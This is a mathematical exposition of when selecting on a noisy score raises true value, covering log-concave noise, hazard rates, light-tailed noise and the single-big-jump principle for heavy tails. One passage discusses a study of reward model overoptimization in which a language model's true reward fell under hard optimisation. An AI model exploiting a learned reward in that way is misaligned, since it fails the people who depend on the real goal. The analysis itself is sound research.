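Let V be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the noise have density f. A score of s requires noise of s − 1 if V is 1 and noise of s if V is 0. The odds that V is 1 are therefore

f(s − 1) / f(s).

The mean of V given a score of exactly s rises with s if and only if this ratio does. For standard Gaussian noise the ratio is e^(s − 1/2), which rises without limit, so a score of 10 makes V = 1 almost certain.

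For standard Cauchy noise, whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²), the ratio is (1 + s²)/(1 + (s − 1)²). It peaks at 2.62 when the score is 1.62, and the mean true value at that exact score is 0.72. The mean falls to 0.55 at a score of 10 and 0.505 at a score of 100. The high scorers are nearly a random sample again, because noise of 100 is almost as likely as noise of 99.

If V can be 0 or c, the exact-score mean never falls as s rises if and only if f(s − c)/f(s) never falls. Saumard and Wellner's 2014 review includes the classical result that this ratio is nondecreasing in s for every c above 0 if and only if f is log-concave. Log-concavity is therefore exactly the condition under which the exact-score mean never falls, whatever the distribution of true value. Checking only c = 1 isn't enough to establish log-concavity, because multiplying a Gaussian density by a ripple with period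 1 leaves f(s − 1)/f(s) unchanged, even if the result has many peaks. For a particular V, a weaker condition may be enough. For example, the s/2 rule for identical distributions covers power laws with finite means, which aren't log-concave.

### Selection above a threshold: the hazard rate

Selection usually keeps everyone above a threshold, and the condition for this kind of selection is weaker. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection Is Worse*, studied threshold selection in a model of competing firms. Half the firms have skill V = 1 and half have V = 0. A firm's performance S is its skill plus noise that is drawn once and stays fixed. The worst-performing firms leave in each round, so the firms that survive many rounds are those with performance above a high threshold.

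The first cut always raises the share of skilled firms. What happens afterwards depends on the hazard rate of the noise, h:

- if h is increasing, the share of skilled firms keeps rising;
- if h is decreasing, or rises first and then falls, the share eventually falls;
- if h becomes constant, the share does too.

The proof uses the same odds as before, with tail functions in place of densities. The odds that a firm scoring above t is skilled are P(X ≥ t − 1) / P(X ≥ t). The logarithm of these odds has derivative h(t) − h(t − 1), where h is the hazard rate of the noise, so the share of skilled firms rises with t exactly when h(t) is above h(t − 1). Raising the threshold slightly removes unskilled firms whose noise is just above t and skilled firms whose noise is just above t − 1. The hazard rate gives the proportion of each group that is removed. If the hazard rate is increasing, the unskilled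 group always shrinks proportionally faster.

Denrell and colleagues classify common noise distributions by the shape of their hazard rates. The table gives their classification for nine of these distributions. It also shows the share of candidates with V = 1 above each of three thresholds, calculated for a standard version of each distribution.

| Noise | Hazard rate | t = 2 | t = 5 | t = 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
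| Gaussian, variance 1 | increasing | 0.87 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Logistic, scale 1 | increasing | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | constant | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Laplace, scale 1 | increasing, then constant | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Inverse Gaussian, both parameters 1 | increasing, then decreasing | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Lognormal | increasing, then decreasing | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Weibull with k = 1/2, tail e^(−√t) | decreasing | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
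| Cauchy | increasing, then decreasing | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Pareto, tail t^(−2) from 1 | decreasing | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.53 |

The list also includes the uniform, Poisson and extreme value distributions, which all have increasing hazard rates, and the Weibull with k above 1, which behaves like the Gaussian. The theorem assumes a density with no upper limit, so it doesn't strictly cover the uniform or the Poisson.

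The shape of the hazard rate determines whether the share of V = 1 rises or falls, but not its limit. The logistic hazard rate increases towards a constant, so the share levels off at 0.73 rather than approaching 1. The inverse Gaussian hazard rate decreases only to 1/2, and the share levels off at 0.62. In the last four rows, the hazard rate falls to zero and the share returns to 0.5. Denrell and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the noise is long-tailed. Under Cauchy noise, the share is highest, at two-thirds, when the threshold is exactly 1, which keeps 37.5% of the candidates, and any stricter selection lowers it.

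The increasing case does not depend on there being only two levels of skill. Theorem 5 of the same paper shows that if the noise has an increasing hazard rate, the threshold mean rises with the threshold for any distribution of V. Raising the threshold from t to t′ multiplies the weight of candidates with true value v by P(X ≥ t′ − v) / P(X ≥ t − v). With an increasing hazard rate this factor increases with v, and the covariance argument from Efron's theorem does the rest. (One line of the printed proof evaluates the noise density at the threshold instead of at the threshold minus the skill, but the argument holds once that is corrected.)

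Denrell and colleagues have no general theorem for the decreasing case, but they conjecture from simulations that average skill eventually falls when skill has an increasing hazard rate and the noise has one that eventually decreases. When V is Gaussian, the gain from selection equals σ_V² times the hazard rate of the score, so the threshold mean falls exactly where that hazard rate falls. For Gaussian V, the conjecture is therefore that the hazard rate still eventually decreases after a Gaussian variable is added to the noise.

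Every log-concave density has a nondecreasing hazard rate, but the converse is false, so the mean true value above a threshold can keep rising with the threshold even where the mean at an exact score falls. Suppose that positive noise has a hazard rate of 0.1 up to 1 and 2 beyond it. Its density jumps from 0.09 to 1.81 at 1, so it isn't log-concave. Let the true value V be 0 or 0.5 with equal probability. A candidate who scores exactly 0.9 has the higher value with probability 0.51. At a score of 1.1, this probability drops to 0.06, because noise of 1.1 has a much higher density than noise of 0.6. Yet the share of candidates with the higher value rises from 0.51 among those scoring above 0.9 to 0.56 among those scoring above 1.1.

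Denrell and colleagues credit *Better May be Worse* (Weibull, Mattsson and Voorneveld, 2007) and Denrell and Liu's 2012 model with showing that a very high outcome can indicate a lower expected value than a moderately high one. That earlier work concerned exact scores, which is the kind of result a funder needs when deciding between two particular proposals. A funder setting a cut-off needs the threshold result instead.

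### Bounded gains and noise with two peaks

Even when expected true value never falls as the score rises, it may stop growing. Gaussian true value with Laplace noise satisfies every condition of Efron's theorem, yet the expected true value given an exact score levels off at σ_V²/b.

A second proof of the theorem in Saumard and Wellner's 2014 review contains a bound that helps to tell the cases apart. With g_V = −ln f_V, the slope of the exact-score mean is at least the smallest value of

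g_X″ / (g_V″ + g_X″)

over all ways of splitting the score. For a Gaussian pair this equals σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²), which is the exact slope. If g_X″ stays above some positive number and g_V″ stays below some finite one, the slope never drops below a fixed positive level, and the mean grows without limit. Laplace noise has g_X″ = 0 everywhere except at its centre, so the bound is zero and guarantees no growth. For logistic noise, g_X″ shrinks towards zero in the tails, and again the bound gives nothing.

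A higher score can also mean a lower expected value when the tails are light. In one example, the funder's proposals have standard Gaussian true values and reviewers make Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. But one proposal in ten goes by chance to a friend of the applicant, who adds ten points. The noise is then usually near 0 and sometimes near 10, so its density has two separate peaks and is not log-concave.

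A proposal that scores 3 almost certainly had an ordinary reviewer, and its expected true value is 2.4. One that scores 9.5 almost certainly had a friendly reviewer, since a true value near 9.5 is much less likely. Without the favour it would have scored −0.5, so its expected true value is −0.4, below the average of all proposals. The expected true value is −3.2 at a score of 6 and rises to 1.6 at a score of 12.

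The mean true value above a threshold can also fall as the threshold rises. Funding the top 27% of proposals, those scoring 1 or more, gives a mean true value of 0.81. Funding only the top 10% gives a mean of almost exactly zero, because almost all of those proposals come from applicants with friends. Raising the threshold to 12 lifts the mean to 1.96, and it grows without limit as the threshold rises further, since the extreme tail of the noise is still Gaussian. A funder who knew only the tails would correctly predict unlimited gains from extreme selection, but could not predict the near-zero mean from funding the top 10%.

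### When true value and noise are dependent

Saumard and Wellner's 2017 paper extends the theorem to some pairs that are not independent. The likelihood-ratio argument still works if V and X have a joint density h(v, x), because the density of V given the score is then proportional to h(v, s − v). The exact-score mean is nondecreasing if, for every s′ above s, the ratio h(v, s′ − v)/h(v, s − v) is nondecreasing in v. With G = −ln h, and apart from technical conditions, this amounts to

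∂²G/∂x² ≥ ∂²G/∂v∂x everywhere.

If true value and noise are independent, the right-hand side is zero and the condition reduces to log-concave noise. Replacing the left-hand side with ∂²G/∂v² gives a condition that ensures expected noise rises with the score. If both conditions hold, so does the full conclusion of Efron's theorem.

For a bivariate Gaussian with correlation ρ between V and X, the full conclusion holds when

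ρ ≥ −min(σ_V/σ_X, σ_X/σ_V).

For a Gaussian pair, requiring only that the expected true value at an exact score never falls as the score rises gives the condition ρ ≥ −σ_V/σ_X, which restates the earlier condition on the covariance. A positive correlation, where better proposals also get more generous reviews, always satisfies this condition.

Saumard and Wellner also check three families of copulas, which are joint distributions of two variables that are each uniform between 0 and 1. Efron's conclusion holds for the Morgenstern family when its parameter is zero or positive, for the Frank family when its parameter is between 0 and 1, and for the Clayton–Oakes family when its parameter is between 1/2 and 1. In all these ranges, V and X are either independent or positively dependent. The second-derivative conditions are sufficient, but a pair that fails them may still have a rising exact-score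 mean. *A constraint on the dynamics of wealth concentration* uses a different sufficient condition for a model in which the two terms are dependent, relying on a theorem that Pellerey and Navarro published in 2022.

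## Noise with a tail lighter than exponential

With Laplace noise, the expected true value of high scorers can level off. If the noise has a tail lighter than exponential and true value has no upper bound, it cannot. Thomas and Kwa proved this in 2023, and it is Theorem 6 in the later paper by Kwa and colleagues. Let V and X be independent, let V have a finite mean and no upper bound, and suppose that

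P(X ≥ t + 1) / P(X ≥ t) → 0 as t grows.

Then E[V | S ≥ t] → ∞.

The theorem puts no condition on the tail of the true value V. V can follow a power law, or it can have a much lighter tail than the noise. In the second case, extreme scores consist almost entirely of noise, but the average true value still grows without limit as the score increases.

### The proof

We want to show that the threshold mean eventually exceeds any target c. For a fixed c, we divide the candidates into a low group with V below c, a middle group with V between c and c + 1, and a high group with V above c + 1. The high group makes up a positive share p of all candidates because V has no upper bound.

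A candidate in the low group needs noise of more than t − c to reach the threshold, so its chance of passing is at most P(X ≥ t − c). A candidate in the high group passes with a probability of at least P(X ≥ t − c − 1). Among the selected candidates, the ratio of the low group to the high group is therefore at most

[P(X ≥ t − c) / P(X ≥ t − c − 1)] · [P(V < c) / p].

The second factor doesn't depend on t. The first is the ratio in the theorem's condition, evaluated at t − c − 1, so it goes to 0 as t grows. The high group therefore eventually outnumbers the low group by any given factor, however rare the high group was at the start.

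We also need to show that a few terrible candidates can't drag the average down. Let m be the mean of V in the low group before selection. Because the noise is independent of V, selecting on the score within that group cannot lower its mean, for the same reason that the threshold mean never falls below the prior mean. The low candidates who pass therefore still average at least m.

Now let A, B and C be the shares of the low, middle and high groups among those selected. Since A + B + C = 1, the threshold mean is at least

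mA + cB + (c + 1)C = c + C − (c − m)A.

This exceeds c when A/C is below 1/(c − m), which is true at every sufficiently high threshold. Because c was arbitrary, the threshold mean goes to infinity.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a study of what happens when developers push a language model hard towards a learned score, contains an earlier special case in Appendix A. Its lemma takes true value V to be Gaussian. If the noise is also Gaussian, expected true value plotted against score is the familiar straight line, which rises without limit. If the noise is instead confined to a small interval of half-width δ, the same line holds approximately. This approximation is for a fixed score as δ shrinks, and it can be well off at high scores. For standard Gaussian V and noise uniform between −0.1 and 0.1, the line gives an expected true value of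 99.67 at a score of 100. The correct figure is 99.91, and it can't be below 99.9 because the noise is at most 0.1. The mean does grow without limit in this case, but only because V is never more than δ below the score.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true reward rose and then fell as they optimised harder. They inferred from the lemma that either the noise broke its assumptions or something other than independent noise caused the fall. Theorem 6 narrows the first possibility but doesn't rule it out, because the theorem concerns only the limit. The mean can still fall on the way to the limit, as it did when one proposal in ten went to the applicant's friend.

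In Majka and El-Mhamdi's summary table, the mean of V always rises to its maximum when the noise is independent and light-tailed. This is true only if "light-tailed" means lighter than exponential, because the mean levels off when V is Gaussian and the noise is Laplace.

### No rate

The proof shows that the threshold mean eventually exceeds any target, but it gives a poor estimate of the threshold needed. Suppose that V and X are both standard Gaussians and the target is 2. The proof guarantees a mean over 2 once the threshold reaches about 9.7, but the mean already passes 2 at a threshold of 3.5. No refinement of the proof could give a general rate, because the mean's growth depends on V and can be arbitrarily slow.

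To see how fast the mean grows for a particular pair, one can look for the likeliest way of splitting a large score. Write g_V = −ln f_V and g_X = −ln f_X, as before. The split into v and s − v has a density proportional to

exp(−g_V(v) − g_X(s − v)).

Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives

g_V′(v) = g_X′(s − v).

If the negative log densities of true value and noise are both convex, the most likely split of a score between the two is where the curves have equal slope. The slope measures how quickly values become rarer. If it is steeper for the noise than for the true value, shifting a little of the score from noise to true value makes the split more likely, until the slopes match.

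When true value and noise are both Gaussian, the equation is v/σ_V² = (s − v)/σ_X², and its solution is the exact formula v = ks. For other pairs of distributions, the corresponding equation gives an approximation that improves as the score rises.

Now let V have density proportional to exp(−v⁴), a much lighter tail than the Gaussian, and let the noise be a standard Gaussian. The slopes are 4v³ and s − v, so

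4v³ + v = s.

When the score rises from 100 to 1,000, the likeliest true value only slightly more than doubles, from about 2.9 to about 6.3. For large s, the likeliest true value is close to (s/4)^(1/3), so it goes to infinity, as the theorem requires, but only as the cube root of the score.

The likeliest value is also very nearly the mean here. Around the equal-slope point the split is approximately Gaussian with variance 1/(g_V″ + g_X″), which gives a standard deviation of 0.10 at a score of 100 and 0.05 at 1,000. Differentiating the equal-slopes equation shows what one more point of score is worth:

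dv/ds = g_X″ / (g_V″ + g_X″).

This fraction appeared in Saumard and Wellner's lower bound on the slope of the exact-score mean. In this example it is 1/(12v² + 1), or about 0.01 at a score of 100.

*Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums* gives the general pattern for two tails that fall like exp(−x^β₁) and exp(−x^β₂), with β₁ > β₂ > 1. When the sum x is large, the lighter-tailed variable's contribution grows like x to the power (β₂ − 1)/(β₁ − 1). For β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 2, that is the cube root of x. The paper traces the rigorous version to Rootzén in 1987 and to Balkema, Klüppelberg and Resnick in 1993, and remarks that this theory is less known than it should be. A Google Scholar search found only 27 citations of the 1993 paper. The rigorous results describe the distribution of the sum, and they require smooth, convex negative log densities with slopes that grow without bound.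 Theorem 6 has a weaker conclusion because it assumes much less.

The table solves the equal-slopes equation for standard Gaussian noise and several kinds of true value.

| Density of V at large v, proportional to | Likeliest V at score 100 | At 1,000 | At 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| e^(−v) | 99 | 999 | 999,999 |
| e^(−v^1.5) | 86 | 954 | 998,500 |
| e^(−v²/2) | 50 | 500 | 500,000 |
| e^(−v⁴) | 2.9 | 6.3 | 63 |
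| e^(−e^v) | 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.8 |

The theorem gives the same guarantee for all five rows. In the first two rows, V has a heavier tail than the noise and accounts for nearly all of a very high score. In the last row, the growth is only logarithmic.

In the fourth row, the mean true value grows without limit as the score rises, but this is of no practical use to a funder, who will never see scores this extreme. Keeping the top 1% by score gives a mean true value of about 0.68. Raising the threshold to 5 keeps about one candidate in 220,000 and gives a mean of 0.94, whereas selecting equally strictly on V itself would give about 1.8. To get a mean of 2, the funder would need a threshold of about 34, which roughly one candidate in 10^232 reaches. Candidates with a true value above 2 are far more common (about one in 540 million), but the funder can't identify them from the score.

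Kwa and colleagues simulated an easier case. They drew N candidates, kept the one with the highest score, and repeated this 100 times for values of N up to 65,536. True value had a standard deviation of 2 and came from either a Gaussian or a t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the winner's true value rose steadily with N. That agrees with the theorem, but the simulation doesn't test the slow cases, because true value had at least as heavy a tail as the noise and four times its variance.

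### The compromise as a picture

The same calculation can be shown on a contour plot of the joint probability density, with V on the horizontal axis and X on the vertical axis. Along each contour, g_V(v) + g_X(x) is constant. All the splits of a score s lie on the 45-degree line from (0, s) to (s, 0). The most likely split is where this line touches the innermost contour it reaches.

When both negative log densities are convex, the contours bulge outwards, so the line V + X = s touches a contour away from the line's ends. For two standard Gaussians, the contours are circles and the line touches one at (s/2, s/2). A high score then comes from a moderately large V and a moderately large X. If the contours bend inwards instead, the likeliest split is at an end of the line, and the score comes mostly from one large term.

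For the density exp(−v⁴) with Gaussian noise, the contour that touches the line for a score of 100 is tall and thin, reaching 98 on the noise axis but only 8.3 on the true-value axis. The line touches it near the top, at V = 2.9 and X = 97.1. It can't touch at the top itself, because the contour is flat there and the line is not. Raising V from 0 to 0.1 makes it only slightly less likely, while cutting the noise from 100 to 99.9 makes the noise about 22,000 times as likely. As the score rises, the same small cut in noise multiplies its likelihood by a factor that grows without bound, while the likelihood of any given true value stays fixed. So the most likely V keeps growing, however slowly.

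Curvature produces the compromise, and you can't always infer it from how fast a tail falls. *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (Lehtomaa, 2015) compares densities proportional to e^(−x+√x) and e^(−x−√x) for positive x. The second has the lighter tail. Yet if two independent draws from the first add up to 100, the split 50 + 50 is about 63 times as likely as 100 + 0, and for the second the ratio is reversed. Both densities are close to the exponential boundary, where small terms can change which split is more likely. Further from the boundary this can't happen in the same way, because if g_X were concave from some point on, its slope would stop growing and the tail could not be lighter than exponential.

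### Noise that falls in jumps

The condition in the theorem uses a step of 1, but the proof works for a step of any size k > 0 if we compare candidates below c with those above c + k. So it is enough for P(X ≥ t + k)/P(X ≥ t) to go to 0 for some fixed k > 0.

This matters when errors come in discrete amounts. Suppose the noise is a Poisson count with mean 1, such as the number of times a reviewer awards the same point twice. The tail function drops only at whole numbers, so with a step of 1/2 the ratio keeps returning to 1. With a step of 1, the ratio shrinks roughly like 1/t, so Theorem 6 applies. If each error were worth 100 points, a step of 100 would work. The geometric distribution's tail function also drops only at whole numbers, but each drop multiplies it by the same constant, so no step works and the theorem doesn't apply. *Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums* lists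 both distributions as exceptions to the regularity its method needs.

Stairs that get longer and longer are a more serious problem. A tail can then lie below every exponential and still fail the condition for every k. Let X take only the values 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with probabilities proportional to exp(−x^1.5), and let V be a standard Gaussian. As the threshold rises, the threshold mean behaves as follows:

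| Threshold | What nearly all selected candidates have | Threshold mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | noise of 10 and V of at least 40 | 40 |
| 53 | noise of 10 and V of at least 43 | 43 |
| 55 | noise of 100 and any V | 0 |
| 100 | noise of 100 and V of at least 0 | 0.8 |
| 340 | noise of 100 and V of at least 240 | 240 |
| 350 | noise of 1,000 and any V | 0 |

Between jumps, the noise cannot increase, so V has to supply every extra point on the threshold. Eventually the required V becomes less probable than the next noise value. Most selected candidates then have that noise value, which exceeds the threshold by such a wide margin that candidates of every quality pass. The threshold mean does not converge, because it keeps climbing to higher peaks and falling back to the prior mean of 0.

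The selection fractions in this example are absurdly small (about 10^(−417) at a threshold of 53), and nobody will meet such noise in practice. But the example shows that the theorem's condition can't be weakened to "the noise has a tail below every exponential". The noise also has to thin out steadily over some fixed distance.

### True value with an upper bound

Many true values have a ceiling. For example, a vaccine can't prevent more than 100% of the cases of a disease. If V has an upper bound b that it can come arbitrarily close to, the threshold mean can't go to infinity, but it approaches b when the noise is lighter than exponential for every step size. The proof is the same, except that we choose c below b and a step k small enough that some candidates have true values above c + k.

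If the true value V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the noise is standard Gaussian, the candidates who score above 5, about one in 140,000, have a mean true value of 0.79. At higher thresholds t, this mean falls short of 1 by roughly 1/t. With exponential noise of the same variance, the mean is 0.58 at every threshold of 1 or more.

Here the choice of step does matter, because a step of 1 would skip over the whole range of V. Take the same uniform V with Poisson noise of mean 1. At a threshold of 100, a candidate passes exactly when its noise is at least 100, whatever its true value, so the mean true value of those that pass is 0.5. At 100.9, a candidate with noise of 100 needs a V of at least 0.9, and the mean is 0.91. At 101 it is 0.5 again. This pattern repeats forever, so rounding the noise to whole points is enough to stop the mean from converging when true value varies by less than a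 point.

The bounded case also shows an error in an example from Kwa and colleagues, which was meant to show that light-tailed, unbiased noise isn't enough without independence. In the example, V is a standard Gaussian, and the noise X is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and 0 otherwise. They give the limit of the threshold mean as 0, but it is 1. At high thresholds, nearly everyone selected has a V between −1 and 1, since only those candidates have any noise to raise their scores. Within that range, V is at most 1 and the Gaussian noise is independent of V, so the mean climbs to 1. The example still supports their point, because the mean levels off at 1 even though V has no upper bound in the whole population and the noise is light-tailed at every level of V.

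## Why one large term explains a large heavy-tailed sum

Two Gaussian variables usually reach a high total by sharing it between them. Two power-law variables almost never do.

Let V and X be independent Pareto variables with tail index 2 and mean 2, so that each exceeds t with probability t^(−2) for t ≥ 1. Suppose the threshold for their sum is 100. Each variable reaches 100 with probability 1 in 10,000, so at least one does with probability about 2 in 10,000. Each reaches 50 with probability 1 in 2,500, so both do with probability 1.6 in 10 million. One large term is therefore about 1,250 times as likely as two medium ones. For two standard Gaussians and a threshold of 8, two medium terms are more likely than one large one. Both variables reach 4 about once in a billion draws, which is about 800,000 times as often as at least one reaches 8.

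The exact probability that the Pareto pair's score reaches 100 is 2.085 in 10,000. So in 96% of the cases that reach 100, one term alone would have been enough. In most of the others, the large term falls slightly short and the ordinary one makes up the difference.

The general rule is the **single-big-jump principle**. If V and X are independent and subexponential, and their tails are comparable, then

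P(V + X ≥ t) ≈ P(V ≥ t) + P(X ≥ t),

and the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as t grows. "Comparable" means that P(V ≥ t)/P(X ≥ t) stays between two positive constants at high t. The right-hand side is also very nearly the probability that the larger of the two terms reaches t, because both terms hardly ever reach t together.

The principle goes back to Čistyakov (1964), in *Theorem on Sums of Independent Random Positive Variables*, who needed it for branching processes, which are models of populations whose members reproduce at random. He showed that, for independent positive variables with the same distribution, if the sum of two is twice as likely as a single variable to exceed t in the limit of large t, then the sum of n is n times as likely. Foss, Korshunov and Zachary (2008), in *Convolutions of long-tailed and subexponential distributions*, credit him with the notion of subexponentiality,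 and they later built their textbook around the principle.

The version for n terms limits what a funder can gain by averaging reviewers. Suppose five reviewers make independent errors with tail function t^(−2). Their average error reaches t when their total error reaches 5t, which has a probability of about 5 · (5t)^(−2), or t^(−2)/5. Using five reviewers instead of one therefore cuts the chance of an extreme error only to about a fifth, however extreme the error. With standard Gaussian errors, it would cut the chance from roughly e^(−t²/2) to roughly e^(−5t²/2).

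### A window over which the tail is flat

The proof needs a way to say that a term is "ordinary" when t is large. A fixed bound such as 10 won't do, because some fraction of ordinary values always lies above it. The bound has to grow with t, but slowly enough that moving the threshold by that amount barely changes the tail function. So we want a function h(t) that goes to infinity while

P(X ≥ t − h(t)) / P(X ≥ t) → 1 and P(X ≥ t + h(t)) / P(X ≥ t) → 1.

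Every long-tailed distribution has such a function, and the construction in the textbook by Foss and colleagues takes only a few lines. Since the noise is long-tailed, for any whole number n, a shift of up to n in either direction eventually changes the tail function by less than any given fraction. For each n, we can therefore choose a point x_n beyond which the change is at most a fraction 1/n, with these points increasing to infinity. We then set h(t) = n between x_n and x_(n+1). Given one such function for V and another for X, the smaller of the two works for both.

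The width h of the window depends on the tail. For a power law, h can be any function that grows more slowly than t, such as √t. If the tail function is t^(−2), the window at a threshold of 100 is 10, and lowering the threshold to 90 raises the tail probability by 23%. At a threshold of 10,000 the window is 100, and lowering the threshold to 9,900 raises the probability by only 2%. For the stretched exponential e^(−√t), h has to grow more slowly than √t. An exponential tail has no such window, because a shift of 1 always changes the tail function by the same factor.

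### The proof in outline

We choose h to be flat for both V and X, and at most t/2. If both terms were below h, the score would be below t. So when the score is at least t, there are three possible cases: V is below h and X makes up the rest, X is below h and V makes up the rest, or both are at least h.

Take the case where V is below h. The noise must then exceed t − h, so the probability is at most P(X ≥ t − h). It is also at least the probability that V lies between −h and h while X is at least t + h, which by independence is

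P(−h < V < h) · P(X ≥ t + h).

The first factor tends to 1 because h goes to infinity, and the tail is flat over the window, so both bounds are close to P(X ≥ t). The probability between them must therefore also be close to P(X ≥ t). The same argument with V and X exchanged gives P(V ≥ t) for the case where X is below h.

It remains to show that the case where both terms are at least h is negligible. For power laws this takes one line. If the score reaches t, at least one term reaches t/2, and the other is still at least h. For two variables with tail function t^(−2), the probability is therefore at most

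2 · h^(−2) · (t/2)^(−2) = (4/h²) · 2t^(−2).

This bound is 4/h² of the main term, a fraction that goes to 0 as h grows. At a threshold of 100 with h = 10, the bound is 4% and the true share is 1.4%. At a threshold of 10,000 with h = 100, the true share is about 0.01%.

For lighter subexponential tails the bound fails, because halving the threshold can multiply the tail function by an enormous factor. We instead use the definition of a subexponential distribution, under which P(V + X ≥ t) is close to 2P(X ≥ t) when V and X both have that distribution. The two cases with one ordinary term already account for nearly all of this probability, so the third case contributes a negligible share.

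Suppose the distributions differ but V's tail function is eventually at most K times that of the noise X. We can then compare V with X′, an independent copy of X. If the noise takes a value x of at least h, V must reach the larger of h and t − x for both terms to be at least h and the sum to be at least t. When h is large enough, V is at most K times as likely as X′ to reach that level. The probability that V and X are both at least h and add up to at least t is therefore at most K times the same probability for two independent copies of the noise, which we have just shown to be negligible.

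The comparability condition can be relaxed. Foss and colleagues (2008) show that it is enough for V to be long-tailed, for the noise to be subexponential and for V's tail to be no heavier than a constant multiple of the noise's. The condition cannot be dropped, even when both variables are subexponential, because the rule can fail if each tail is far heavier than the other at some thresholds. Their Theorem 20 shows that the rule fails for a subexponential pair exactly when the chance that both terms are moderately large does not become negligible, which is also when the sum V + X is not subexponential.

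The single-large-term explanation also depends on independence. Suppose some proposals are more ambitious than others, and ambition multiplies both the true value and the reviewer's error. If ambition has a power-law tail and nothing else varies much, a very high score usually comes from a very ambitious proposal, for which V and X are both large. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) studies this kind of dependence, where the terms are independent once some shared factor is known, and includes a case in which a single big jump accounts for only some fraction of the high totals.

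The proof gives a limit, and some tails approach it slowly. For the Pareto pair, the principle predicts that 2% of scores reach 10, but 3% do. For two variables with tail function e^(−√t), a single term reaches 100 in 87% of the cases where the total does, compared with 96% for the Pareto pair. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) reports from a numerical test that the largest term of a power-law sum predicts the sum's tail reliably even near the peak of the distribution. The error for the Pareto pair at a threshold of 10 is a reason not to rely on this in general.

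### From compromise to all-or-nothing

Let V and X be positive with densities proportional to exp(−v^k) and exp(−x^k). On the contour plot of their joint density, v^k + x^k is constant along each contour. Take the contour that meets both axes at 100, and see how large a total it reaches where the two terms are equal:

| k | Contour | Equal terms on the contour | Their total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
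| 2 | quarter circle, bulging outwards | 70.7 and 70.7 | 141 |
| 1 | straight line | 50 and 50 | 100 |
| 1/2 | curve bending inwards | 25 and 25 | 50 |

With k = 2, two equal terms give a larger total than a single large term of the same improbability, so a high score is most likely to come from both terms equally. With k = 1/2, two equal terms give only half the total of the single large term, so a high score is most likely to come almost entirely from one term. With k = 1, the contours coincide with the lines of equal score, so all ways of splitting a given score between the two terms are equally likely.

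The density when two terms split t evenly is proportional to exp(−2(t/2)^k) = exp(−2^(1−k) · t^k). When one term is t and the other is 0, the density is proportional to exp(−t^k), with the same constant. The factor 2^(1−k) is above 1 when k is below 1, so the even split has the lower density, and the reverse holds when k is above 1.

The change at k = 1 is abrupt only in the limit of large scores. With k = 0.9, the lopsided split is only 1.8 times as likely as the even one at a score of 10, but about 90 times as likely at 100 and over 10^15 times as likely at 1,000.

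Multiplying just a few light-tailed quantities can produce a heavy tail with an exponent below 1. According to the textbook, two exponential factors or three Gaussian ones are enough. If a project's benefit were the product of three independent Gaussian factors, its tail function would fall no faster than about exp(−c · t^(2/3)) for some constant c.

The next table gives the chance that one of two independent draws from the same distribution makes up more than 90% of their sum.

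| Distribution of each term | Total of exactly 100 | Total of exactly 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power law, tail t^(−2) from 1 | 98% | 99.98% |
| Lognormal (ln X is standard Gaussian) | 97% | over 99.99% |
| Stretched exponential, tail e^(−√t) | 88% | 99.96% |
| Exponential | 20% | 20% |
| Standard Gaussian | practically 0 | practically 0 |

Lehtomaa proves the general pattern for non-negative variables with smooth densities. Under a technical condition, as the sum of two such variables grows, one term tends to contribute nearly all of it if the density is log-convex beyond some point, and the two tend to contribute equally if it is log-concave there. Neither need happen at the boundary between these cases. For example, when two gamma variables have the same shape and rate, the share that one contributes has the same distribution whatever the total. *Laplace's first law of errors applied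 to diffusive motion* (2024) finds the same boundary for sums of a diffusing particle's successive jumps.

Mathematicians define "a single big jump" in different ways, and the definitions can disagree near the boundary between light and heavy tails. If two draws come from the light-tailed density proportional to e^(−x−√x), one of them supplies almost all of a large total, which is a single big jump in Lehtomaa's sense. It is not one in the textbook's sense, because the larger draw reaches t by itself in only about 23% of the cases where the total does. The tail is so close to exponential that each point from the smaller draw makes it nearly e times as likely that the larger draw is big enough. The larger draw therefore usually falls a few points short of t, and the smaller one makes up the difference.

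### Heavy-tailed, long-tailed and subexponential

A heavy tail is one that is not bounded by any decaying exponential, so it can fall in steps. One of the textbook's examples has a tail function that drops to a quarter of its value at every power of 2 and is constant in between. It lies between t^(−2) and 4t^(−2), so it is as heavy as a power law. But noise that has passed 1,023 has only a one-in-four chance of exceeding 1,024, and the same happens just below every later power of 2. The distribution is therefore heavy-tailed but not long-tailed, and its tail cannot be flat over a growing window that spans a step.

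Every subexponential distribution is long-tailed. To see why, suppose a positive variable often fell within a fixed distance a below a high threshold t. A second copy larger than a would then push the total over t. These cases would add to those in which a single copy exceeds t, so the total would be more than twice as likely as one copy to exceed t, which contradicts subexponentiality.

Not every long-tailed distribution is subexponential. In the proof above, the two cases with one ordinary term needed only the flat window, which every long-tailed distribution has, and only the third case used subexponentiality. A long-tailed distribution is therefore subexponential exactly when, for two independent copies, the probability that both exceed h(t) and their sum exceeds t becomes negligible compared with P(X ≥ t). Foss and colleagues attribute this criterion to Asmussen and others.

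We can build an example that fails it by controlling the hazard rate. Let positive noise start with a hazard rate of 1. It is then exponential for the time being, and for two independent copies

P(X₁ + X₂ ≥ t) / P(X ≥ t) = 1 + t.

This ratio reaches 3 at t = 2. We then lower the hazard rate to 1/2 and keep it constant until the ratio reaches 4, at t = 10. We lower it to 1/3 until the ratio reaches 5, at about t = 87, then to 1/4 until the ratio reaches 6, at about t = 240,000, and so on. The ratio always reaches the next integer because it eventually grows without limit under a constant hazard rate.

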